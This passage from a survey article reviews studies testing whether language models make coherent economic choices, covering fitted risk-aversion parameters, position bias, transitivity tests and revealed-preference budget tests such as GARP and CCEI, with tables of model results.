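| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 0.977 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.897 |
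| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.939 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.634 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.822 |
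| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.886 |

Fit is R² for the seven open-weight models and pseudo-R² for the five closed ones.

Cycles were rare. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, and every other model scored at least 0.957. Some of Haiku's cycles may be noise, because Buchanan and Foster inferred its rankings from 25 answers per question, too few to identify the favourite reliably when two portfolios are nearly tied. This explanation doesn't apply to the open-weight models, because their logits contain no sampling noise.

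The models did much worse when two labels stood for the same portfolio. GPT-4o picked one of the two labels less than 0.5% of the time. The models also did badly when a third portfolio was added to the list, scoring from 0.122 (Gemma 4) to 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B). A score of 0.122 means the odds between the original two portfolios changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means a factor of about 1.2.

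The scores in these two columns are easy to misread because they are calculated from logits and therefore depend on κ. A model with a low κ has small logit gaps everywhere, so its odds can't change much and its scores look good. Dividing a change in log-odds by κ converts it into units of utility, each worth roughly one point of return. By this rough measure, the third portfolio shifted Gemma 4's preferences by about 1.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 4.2, which reverses their order in the table.

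The results on mirrored questions support this reading. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on identical options, but position determined only 4% of its choices between a higher return and a lower risk, the lowest rate of the seven open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on identical options, 0.836, but position determined 14% of its choices. Buchanan and Foster suggest that scores on identical and irrelevant options are correlated because the same sensitivity to position lowers both. Part of the correlation may simply come from κ.

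All twelve models were risk averse. The highest β was 3.7 times the lowest, so two firms that give the same instruction to agents built on different models could end up with quite different portfolios.

### How much depends on the wording and the formula

The standard errors of these estimates are tiny, but they don't account for changes in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open-weight models with two other wordings. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both, so the most cautious model in the main experiment became an average one. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the prompt presented the portfolios in a compact format, and it would then prefer the 8% portfolio over the 6% one. Gemma 4 was much steadier, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050. It is therefore safer to conclude that all the models are risk averse than to rank them by β.

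The utility formula fits the open-weight models well, with an R² of at least 0.886, partly because of the choice of questions. The algorithm favoured pairs with large differences in return and risk, which tend to raise R². When Buchanan and Foster drew the pairs at random, R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. The estimates of β hardly changed, which suggests that the formula captures the general trade-off but misses much of the detail.

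The formula is also implausible for large gains, because the value it assigns to a return x, x − βx², peaks when x is 1/(2β) and then falls. At Ministral's β, the peak is at a return of 44%, so a gain of 60% would be worth no more than a gain of 28%. Gains of 60% would not be unusual with standard deviations as high as 55%. Buchanan and Foster use the formula as an approximation. They mention richer alternatives, such as prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently, but don't compare how well these fit.

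The fit is weaker for some closed models, especially Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with a pseudo-R² of 0.425, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 0.634. These values aren't directly comparable with the R² of the open-weight models. Pseudo-R² measures how much better the fitted formula predicts individual answers than a baseline that ignores the portfolios' features. It can be low because the formula is wrong, or because many choices are close to 50/50, which makes individual answers hard to predict even with the right formula. The published numbers don't show which explains Sonnet's low value.

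When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β they chose, their procedure recovered that value almost exactly, which supports the method itself.

### One token, no deliberation

An agent in use normally writes a full answer, which may not match its first token. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first token with the written answer on opinion questions. The two differed 66% of the time for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 13% of the time for the 70B version, often because the model declined to answer. Buchanan and Foster's prompt ends with "I choose Option", which leaves less room for a preamble or a refusal, so the problem is probably smaller in their experiment. But Llama 3.1 70B still gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B.

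Buchanan and Foster also asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. All four remained risk averse, but β fell for two of them and rose for the other two. Qwen 3 8B's β rose from 0.0031 to 0.0039, just above the value at which the 8% and 6% portfolios tie (0.0038), so the model would switch from the 8% portfolio to the 6% one.

Reasoning also made position bias worse in these models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. Reasoning raised κ by a smaller factor, so the bias also grew in units of utility, from about 4 points of return to 14.

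Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found the opposite on factual questions, where asking models to think step by step reduced position bias in most cases. Models trained to reason at length showed almost no bias. The study measured how much accuracy changed when the correct answer moved among four positions. In the worst case, Qwen 3 1.7B's accuracy varied by 57 percentage points. Perhaps reasoning helps on factual questions because it can find the right answer wherever it appears in the list. When a trade-off depends on taste, there is no right answer to find, so a small model may argue for the option it read first.

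Models trained to reason also seem to handle gambles differently from conversational models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices based on three pairs of gambles. The order of the options made almost no difference to the reasoning models, and their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. For conversational models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5, and order mattered a great deal. Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answer without this kind of reasoning, so their finding of universal risk aversion may not extend to reasoning models, which now do most of the long tasks.

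### Newer models and other decisions

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested newer models with a different method. They offered a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens (points in a game) and a 50% chance of nothing, and varied the sure amount the model could take instead. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount when it reaches about 10 tokens, the gamble's average payoff, while a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount.

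Most of the 2026 models switched close to the risk-neutral point. Reversing the order of the options had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. It was more cautious, especially when choosing on behalf of a person, and reversing the order moved its switching point by almost a full token.

But when the stakes were in dollars, these models became more cautious as the amount grew. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of a gamble's average payoff for certainty when that average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up roughly nothing at $10 and 8% at $10 million. Buchanan and Foster's formula uses percentage returns, so it treats a $1,000 account and a $10 million one alike.

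The models were also more cautious about investments than about abstract gambles. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a certain return and one with an equal chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to risk-neutral in most other scenarios, would accept a certain return at least 20% below the risky fund's 7% average. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, that means a β of at least about 0.033, nearly three times Ministral's. A pension fund has good reasons for caution, so the models may have been responding sensibly to the client. Even so, a β measured on portfolios without an owner would have predicted the wrong choice.

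Mikaelson and colleagues don't fit a single utility function to their results, because they think the research so far, including Buchanan and Foster's, doesn't support one. Buchanan and Foster likewise limit their conclusions to portfolio choice in their conference slides, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026), and treat other decisions as a separate question.

A model's relative caution may carry over between tasks better than its β does. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), six models steered a drone, prioritised patients and invested money. In each task, the model rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose how boldly to act. Five of the six ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money.

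The agreement among those five models is perfect only because Sun and colleagues removed Grok 4, which did not fit the pattern. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the other two tasks was 0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with six models. Grok 4 was bold with the drone but the most cautious investor of the six, so a firm could not have used its drone results to predict how it would manage money.

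## Testing whether pairwise choices are transitive

The simplest test of coherence is to offer an agent each pair from a set of three options. For example, the agent might choose between loans A and B, then between B and C, then between A and C. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them match the six possible rankings of the loans. The other two are cycles, in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or makes the opposite choice each time.

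A model that flips a coin for every answer passes the transitivity test 75% of the time. A model with a 90% pass rate still produces cycles 40% as often as the coin-flipper. The lowest transitivity score in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, 0.857, is closer to the coin-flipper's score than to a perfect one.

The baseline also depends on how the tester counts. Some testers look only at cases where the model has chosen A over B and B over C, and check whether it then chooses A over C. A coin-flipper passes that version half the time. Luck helps much less when all the choices among a larger set of options have to fit one ranking. For n options, the share of answer patterns that do so is

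n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2)

This is 75% for three options, 37.5% for four, about 12% for five and 0.24% for seven.

### Passing without reading the options

A model can also pass by always picking the option listed first. If the three questions are "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C", it picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which fits the ranking A, B, C. It would get a perfect score with any number of loans if the tester always listed them in the same order, because its choices would match that order. But if the last question is "C or A", the model picks C over A, which creates a cycle. If the tester randomly shuffles the order within each question, the model passes 75% of the time, the same rate as choosing by coin flip.

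Testers usually control for a model's habit of choosing by position by asking every question in both orders. Comparing the two answers exposes this habit, because the model contradicts itself on every pair. But if the tester pools the answers, each loan wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the model looks indifferent between all the loans, which doesn't violate transitivity.

### Transitivity when answers vary

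A language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so testers need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. Let P(A,B) be the probability that the model chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½

The model may sometimes pick the option it ranks lower, but its more frequent choices have to form a ranking.

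The mixture model of transitive preference allows for a different kind of variation. It supposes that the chooser holds several rankings, draws one at random for each question and answers by it. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The share of draws that do both of the first two things is at least P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1, so P(A,C) can't be lower than that. Rearranging gives

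P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

With up to five options, choices fit a mixture of rankings if they satisfy this inequality for every three options in every order. With more than five, they must also satisfy further conditions.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples showing that a model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time. It satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum in the inequality is 1.5, so no mixture of rankings could produce its choices. Now suppose it chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time. The sum is 0.8, so a mixture could produce these choices, but the model's more frequent choices form a cycle. The same thing happens with the three groups of writers in the earlier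 example on next-word prediction, where each group is coherent but the majority isn't.

The second case is more dangerous for a client whose agent runs at a low temperature, because a low temperature turns a 60% tendency into a stable cycle.

Testers also need to repeat each question enough times to tell which answer the model gives more often. Suppose a model ranks the loans A, B, C and follows this ranking in 60% of its answers to each question. If a tester asks each question once, the model will produce a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as if it answered at random. If the tester repeats each question and takes the majority answer, the chance of a false cycle is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a majority answer matches the ranking. The chance is still 13% with 25 repeats and falls to 2% with about 100. For a model that follows its ranking 90% of the time, five repeats bring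 the chance below 1%.

Psychologists have had similar difficulty testing transitivity in human subjects. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered the data behind Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive choice and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking.

### Llama models and gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, which found that ten Llama models generally satisfied transitivity, used gambles from this research on people. In one pair, the model chose between a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, and each model saw every pair within each set in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds. The ten models made 60,000 choices in total.

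The researchers pooled the answers from the two orders, which gave them 20 per pair in each format. They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the answers support a transitive model and one that allows any probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from prompts that used percentages and dollar signs, which suggests that the number format can matter, but 11 cases are too few to be sure.

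These results are weaker evidence of rational choice than they seem. If a language model flipped coins or always picked the first gamble, its pooled probabilities would be near one half for every pair, which a mixture of rankings can easily produce. With five gambles, only about 5% of all possible combinations of probabilities fit the mixture model, so the Bayes factor strongly favours the mixture model when a language model's probabilities are among them. Results for the base versions of Llama, which Meta had not trained to hold conversations, consistently favoured the mixture model, but so would choices made without any preference. The benchmark therefore shows that strong cycles were rare in these language models, but not that they had rankings.

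### Order effects and averages

Wasson and colleagues avoided both pooling and repeats by reading each choice probability directly from the model's token probabilities and analysing the two orders separately. Their questions were about ethics rather than money, but the method works for any set of options. Five models, none of which reasoned before answering, chose which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which made 21 pairs. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in both orders gave 60 sets of choices.

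Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. This is far more than random answers would produce, since only 0.24% of possible answer patterns among seven options fit a ranking. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, whether a ranking existed, or which principles violated transitivity. In one set, it nearly reversed Grok's ranking, as a tendency to favour one position would.

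Only 8 of the 60 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, passed a stricter test, in which the model had to follow a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. The mixture model fitted only 13 sets, but this is less worrying, because a decisive model can fail by a tiny margin when its probabilities are known exactly. For example, probabilities of 98%, 98% and 94% break the inequality because 0.98 + 0.98 − 0.94 = 1.02, which exceeds 1, but few clients would notice the difference.

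When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models passed both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on average even though it had failed in all 12 sets. An average of several mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings, so a model that passes this test in every set must pass on average, but a model that fails in some or all sets can pass on average too. A firm that averages its tests over many client prompts could therefore certify a ranking that its agent doesn't follow for any client.

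### Testing all four expected-utility axioms

Transitivity is only one of the four axioms behind expected utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four, with "A", "B" and "Indifferent" as the permitted answers:

- Completeness: the model sees each pair in both orders and fails if its choice changes or it replies that it can't decide.
- Transitivity: the model compares all three pairs in a set of three options and fails if its choices form a cycle.
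- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the model should switch from one option to the other only once.
- Independence: a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic experiments on models without reasoning have no sound basis, because these models often fail even basic requirements.

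The gain may partly reflect better arithmetic. The prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so those questions had right answers. In the continuity example, the gamble's average payoff reaches $20 when the chance of $30 is 50%, and a model that switches back and forth has probably miscalculated. Much of what these two tests measure is therefore accuracy rather than coherence. The completeness and transitivity tests often left the goal open, so they provide better evidence about the model's own preferences. But the completeness test counts "undecidable" as a failure, so it would penalise an agent that recognised a gap in its ranking.

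A model's reasoning may also fail to determine its answer. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen 3 8B a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and decided to answer "Indifferent", but then answered B, the $30.

Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotion makes choices less coherent. They either told the model to act as a person feeling fear, anger, sadness or joy, or altered its internal activations to produce the emotion. Both methods made choices modestly less coherent, and stronger versions had a larger effect.

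Emotional prompts had a much larger effect on what the models preferred. Models told to act mildly afraid never chose to gamble, however good the odds. An agent that refuses every gamble can be perfectly coherent, so a client who wanted growth couldn't tell from a test of the axioms that the prompt had changed the agent's attitude to risk.

### The claim that coherence grows with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models develop coherent preferences as they become larger and more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $10 or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. Each model answered 20 times per pair, ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and bell-shaped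 noise with a spread of σₓ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability, which is one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by checking how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% of a simulated coin-flipper's choices. Across the 23 models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes produced a cycle of choices.

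Position bias can't explain these results, even though the researchers pooled answers from both orders of the options. A model that always picked the first option would split its pooled answers evenly, but GPT-4o gave the same answer about 90% of the time on average. The questions were hypothetical, so the results don't show whether the fitted utilities predict a model's behaviour in real tasks.

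### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when one of the options improves. A model that chooses a decent generator over a week's holiday should also choose an excellent generator over the same holiday. If it chooses the holiday instead, and also prefers the excellent generator to the decent one, its preferences form a cycle.

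Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes, taken mostly unchanged from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Each outcome and its six versions formed a ladder of seven rungs. Ajayi and colleagues kept only the ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could recover. They then compared every rung with 30 other statements, asking each question ten times with the options in each order, and checked whether an outcome's share of wins ever fell as the outcome improved.

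When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences had no fall. The table shows the share of sequences without a fall for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
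| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the smallest GPT-5.4 model. Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning.

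A model can score high on this test without having sensible preferences, because a sequence that never changes also has no fall. A model that always picked the first option would choose each rung in half of its comparisons and score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but with reasoning, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model tested. Part of its high score may therefore come from ignoring the improvements.

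A low score can be misleading too. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1%, although its sequences closely followed a steady trend. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's probabilities directly, so even tiny decreases lowered its score. Counts out of 20 would have hidden many of these decreases.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. A seven-rung sequence has six steps, and a fall at any step makes the sequence fail. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of the steps were in order. A model can therefore get most comparisons right, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still fail on many sequences.

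The options also differ in how far apart they are in value. Three outcomes drawn at random from Mazeika and colleagues' list might be a coffee mug, $500,000 and an asteroid impact, and even a crude ranking will rarely produce a cycle among those. Neighbouring rungs of a ladder are much closer in value. Under the utility formula, if the noise in each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses the better outcome 99.8% of the time when the two are 4 units apart, but only 61% of the time when they are 0.4 units apart.

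The claims about scale also rest on different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while Ajayi and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from three sizes of GPT-5.4. Coherence could rise across the wider range without rising steadily within one family. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. If so, a model's size would be a poor guide to its coherence.

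For an agent that shops or compares loans, the ladders are the more relevant test, because products on the same page usually resemble neighbouring rungs more than they resemble a mug and an asteroid. How much the reversals would cost depends on whether they happen only when two options are nearly tied. Ajayi and colleagues think they also happen when preferences are strong, because the models usually chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials. But they set the temperature to zero, at which even a tiny difference in logits produces the same answer almost every time. Measuring the logits would show which reversals involved near-ties and which involved strong preferences that contradicted each other.

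## Testing whether spending choices fit any utility function

Many economic decisions are about how much of several things to buy. An agent that shops for an office kitchen divides a budget between rice and beans, and an agent that manages savings divides money among funds. In a budget test, the agent makes such a division many times while the tester changes the prices. The tester learns more from each division than from a choice between two options, because the agent passes over every other bundle it could have afforded.

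Suppose rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and the agent spends $9 on 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, written (4,1). The prices then swap, and the agent spends $9 on (1,4). In the first round, (1,4) would have cost only $6. The agent could have bought it and had $3 left for more food, so it revealed that it prefers (4,1). In the second round, (4,1) would have cost only $6, so the agent revealed that it prefers (1,4). If it always prefers more food to less, no utility function can explain both purchases.

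### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of rounds. Let xₜ be the bundle that the agent buys in round t and pₜ the prices in that round, so that pₜ·x is what a bundle x would cost. The agent directly reveals that it prefers xₜ to xₛ if it could have afforded xₛ in round t:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

Preferences can also follow from a chain, as when the agent reveals that it prefers x₁ to x₂ and x₂ to x₃. GARP requires that if the agent prefers xₜ to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ didn't cost less than xₛ in round s:

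pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (A concave function is one in which extra units add less and less.) As Andrews sets out, both conditions are also equivalent to a third, which a computer can check. Each round must have a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar in that round, such that for every pair of rounds

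uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

For the rice and beans, these inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

The theorem doesn't identify the utility function. Suppose the agent had instead bought (3,3) in both rounds. If r is the kilos of rice and b the kilos of beans, its utility could be the smaller of r and b, or the smaller of 3r + b and r + 3b. Both functions make (3,3) the best purchase in both rounds. But if rice rises to $4, beans cost $1 and the budget is $15, an agent with the first function still buys (3,3), while one with the second buys 15 kilos of beans and no rice. A principal who knew only that the agent had passed the test couldn't predict which purchase it would make.

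### How large is a violation?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers usually also report the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, they multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 when deciding which other bundles the agent could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e that leaves no contradictions. In the first example, each rejected bundle cost $6 out of a budget of $9. If e is above 2/3, the agent could still have afforded the rejected bundle with money to spare in both rounds, so the contradiction remains. At 2/3 there is no money to spare, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 2/3.

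This number has a meaning in dollars. Whatever the agent's utility function, one of the two bundles must be at least as good as the other. When the agent bought the other bundle, it paid $9 although it could have had something at least as good for $6, so it wasted at least a third of its budget in at least one round. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that a violation could also mean that preferences changed between purchases, but an observer can calculate the cost without being able to see preferences. A change in the agent's tastes also wouldn't justify the purchase to a client whose own tastes stayed the same.

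The money-pump index measures the share of the agent's spending that a trader could extract as profit. A trader with access to both sets of prices could buy (4,1) for $6 and sell it to the agent for $9, then do the same with (1,4). The trader would make $6 from the agent's total spending of $18, so the index is 6/18, or one third.

The CCEI and the money-pump index can differ widely. Suppose the agent buys (4,1) in the first round and (3,3) in the second. In the first round, (3,3) would have cost exactly $9, the agent's whole budget, so any cut to that budget would have made it unaffordable. The CCEI is therefore 1, although the purchases violate GARP and the money-pump index is about 17%. Andrews proves that testers can avoid such exact ties by drawing prices at random, provided that the agent spends its whole budget and decides each round separately. Near ties can still occur. If the second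 purchase is (2.8, 3.1), the CCEI is 0.97 and the money-pump index is 18%. The CCEI is lenient here because it counts only the smaller possible mistake, wasting 30 cents in the first round, although the agent may instead have wasted $3 in the second.

### Would a random chooser fail?

Random choosers can pass budget tests, just as they can pass tests of transitivity. In the two rounds above, an agent fails only if it buys more than 3 kilos of rice in the first and more than 3 kilos of beans in the second. An agent that divides its money at random does each of these a third of the time, so it passes 8 times out of 9.

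More rounds make the test much harder to pass. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated random choosers who divided money between two goods in 25 rounds, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. More goods can make the test easier to pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that if the number of rounds stays fixed while the number of goods grows, GARP eventually rules out almost nothing. A violation requires baskets that lean towards particular goods in a particular pattern, and random baskets of hundreds of goods rarely do. Testing choices over a realistic shopping list therefore requires many more rounds.

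Tests with only two goods have a different weakness, which is that a perfect score is no evidence of transitivity. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues note in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) that with two goods, every set of purchases that violates GARP includes two rounds that directly contradict each other. An agent with cyclic preferences that always buys the bundle it prefers to every other affordable one never produces such a pair, so it would pass. With three or more goods, longer cycles can occur without any two rounds directly contradicting each other.

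Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, applied GARP to the choices of 154 people who had divided money among three assets in 50 rounds. Only 20 of them (13%) passed this harder version of the test.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Chen and colleagues ran the first budget test of a language model, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, and they repeated this 100 times in each of four domains: two risky assets, money now and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997. They also randomly assigned 347 Americans to three versions of the test. Those who took GPT-3.5's version had average CCEIs between 0.963 and 0.985, while averages in earlier studies of people ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

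The estimated preferences make this result less impressive. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters: the weight on one of the two payoffs and a curvature that determines how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper good. GPT-3.5's weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and its curvature was between 0.47 and 0.52. People's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and their curvatures from 0.33 to 0.98.

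When both parameters are one half, the best division gives each good points in proportion to how much of it one point buys. If one point buys three units of A or one unit of B, 75 points go to A and 25 to B. GPT-3.5 may have applied this arithmetic rule regardless of what the goods were. Its choices could then be perfectly coherent, but they would be weak evidence of what it values, because the rule treats a stranger's money the same way as tomatoes.

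Such a rule would also help explain why GPT-3.5 became less consistent when the researchers stated prices differently. The original prompts gave the number of units that one point would buy. When the prompts instead gave the number of points that one unit cost, the average CCEI fell to about 0.9 in three domains and to 0.698 in the one about sharing money. A model that kept putting more points on the larger number would now favour the more expensive good. Quantities had followed prices almost perfectly in the original experiment, but this relationship nearly disappeared for risk and time after the change. People also became less consistent, but the change affected them less than GPT-3.5.

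Chen and colleagues cite research linking people's consistency scores to their occupation, income and wealth. That link may not hold for language models, because people with high scores may also be better with numbers or pay more attention to money, whereas a model can score well by following a rule that ignores what it is buying. Neither this experiment nor the later budget tests of language models measured what a client would have lost.

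### Later models and role prompts

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests of risk and sharing on four newer models. In the baseline version, the model answered one round at a time and could see its earlier answers. In one variation it answered all 25 rounds in a single reply, and in another it picked from 21 listed divisions. The table shows the average CCEI for risk, then for sharing.

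| Model | One round at a time | All rounds at once | Listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people averaged between 0.881 and 0.980 for risk and between 0.860 and 0.967 for sharing. The two large models were more consistent than people in every version, while the small ones were often less consistent than people when the format changed. A list of options can force small violations by leaving out the division the agent prefers. This can't explain much of the drop, because the large models chose from the same kind of list and their scores did not drop.

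The baseline scores may overstate how consistent an agent would be in practice, because a model that can see its earlier answers can copy their pattern. An agent that starts a new conversation for each purchase can't do this.

Findings conflict on whether giving a model a role changes its CCEI. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini different roles and reported an average CCEI of 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist. If these scores are right, the economist's budgets had to shrink by an average of 70% to remove its contradictions. But Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas, including several occupations, and none significantly changed any model's score. Wen also lists a score of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 as a comparison, but the study cited as its source reports scores of at least 0.997. Wang and colleagues' result is more credible,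 though they didn't test o1-mini.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) extended budget tests to ethics. In 160 rounds, 39 models chose among sets of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. Each answer used up part of a budget, so a model that moved further on one question had less room to move on the others. Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers who faced the same options. Only seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the random choosers, and about two would be expected to do so by luck. Seror emphasises that every developer had at least one model among the seven. However, the other 32 models weren't clearly more consistent than chance, and some of them picked "Option 1" in every round.

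The newest model in these experiments is a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. No one appears to have published a budget test of models released in 2026, so the high scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are the best available guide to how current models would do.

### When the payoffs are uncertain

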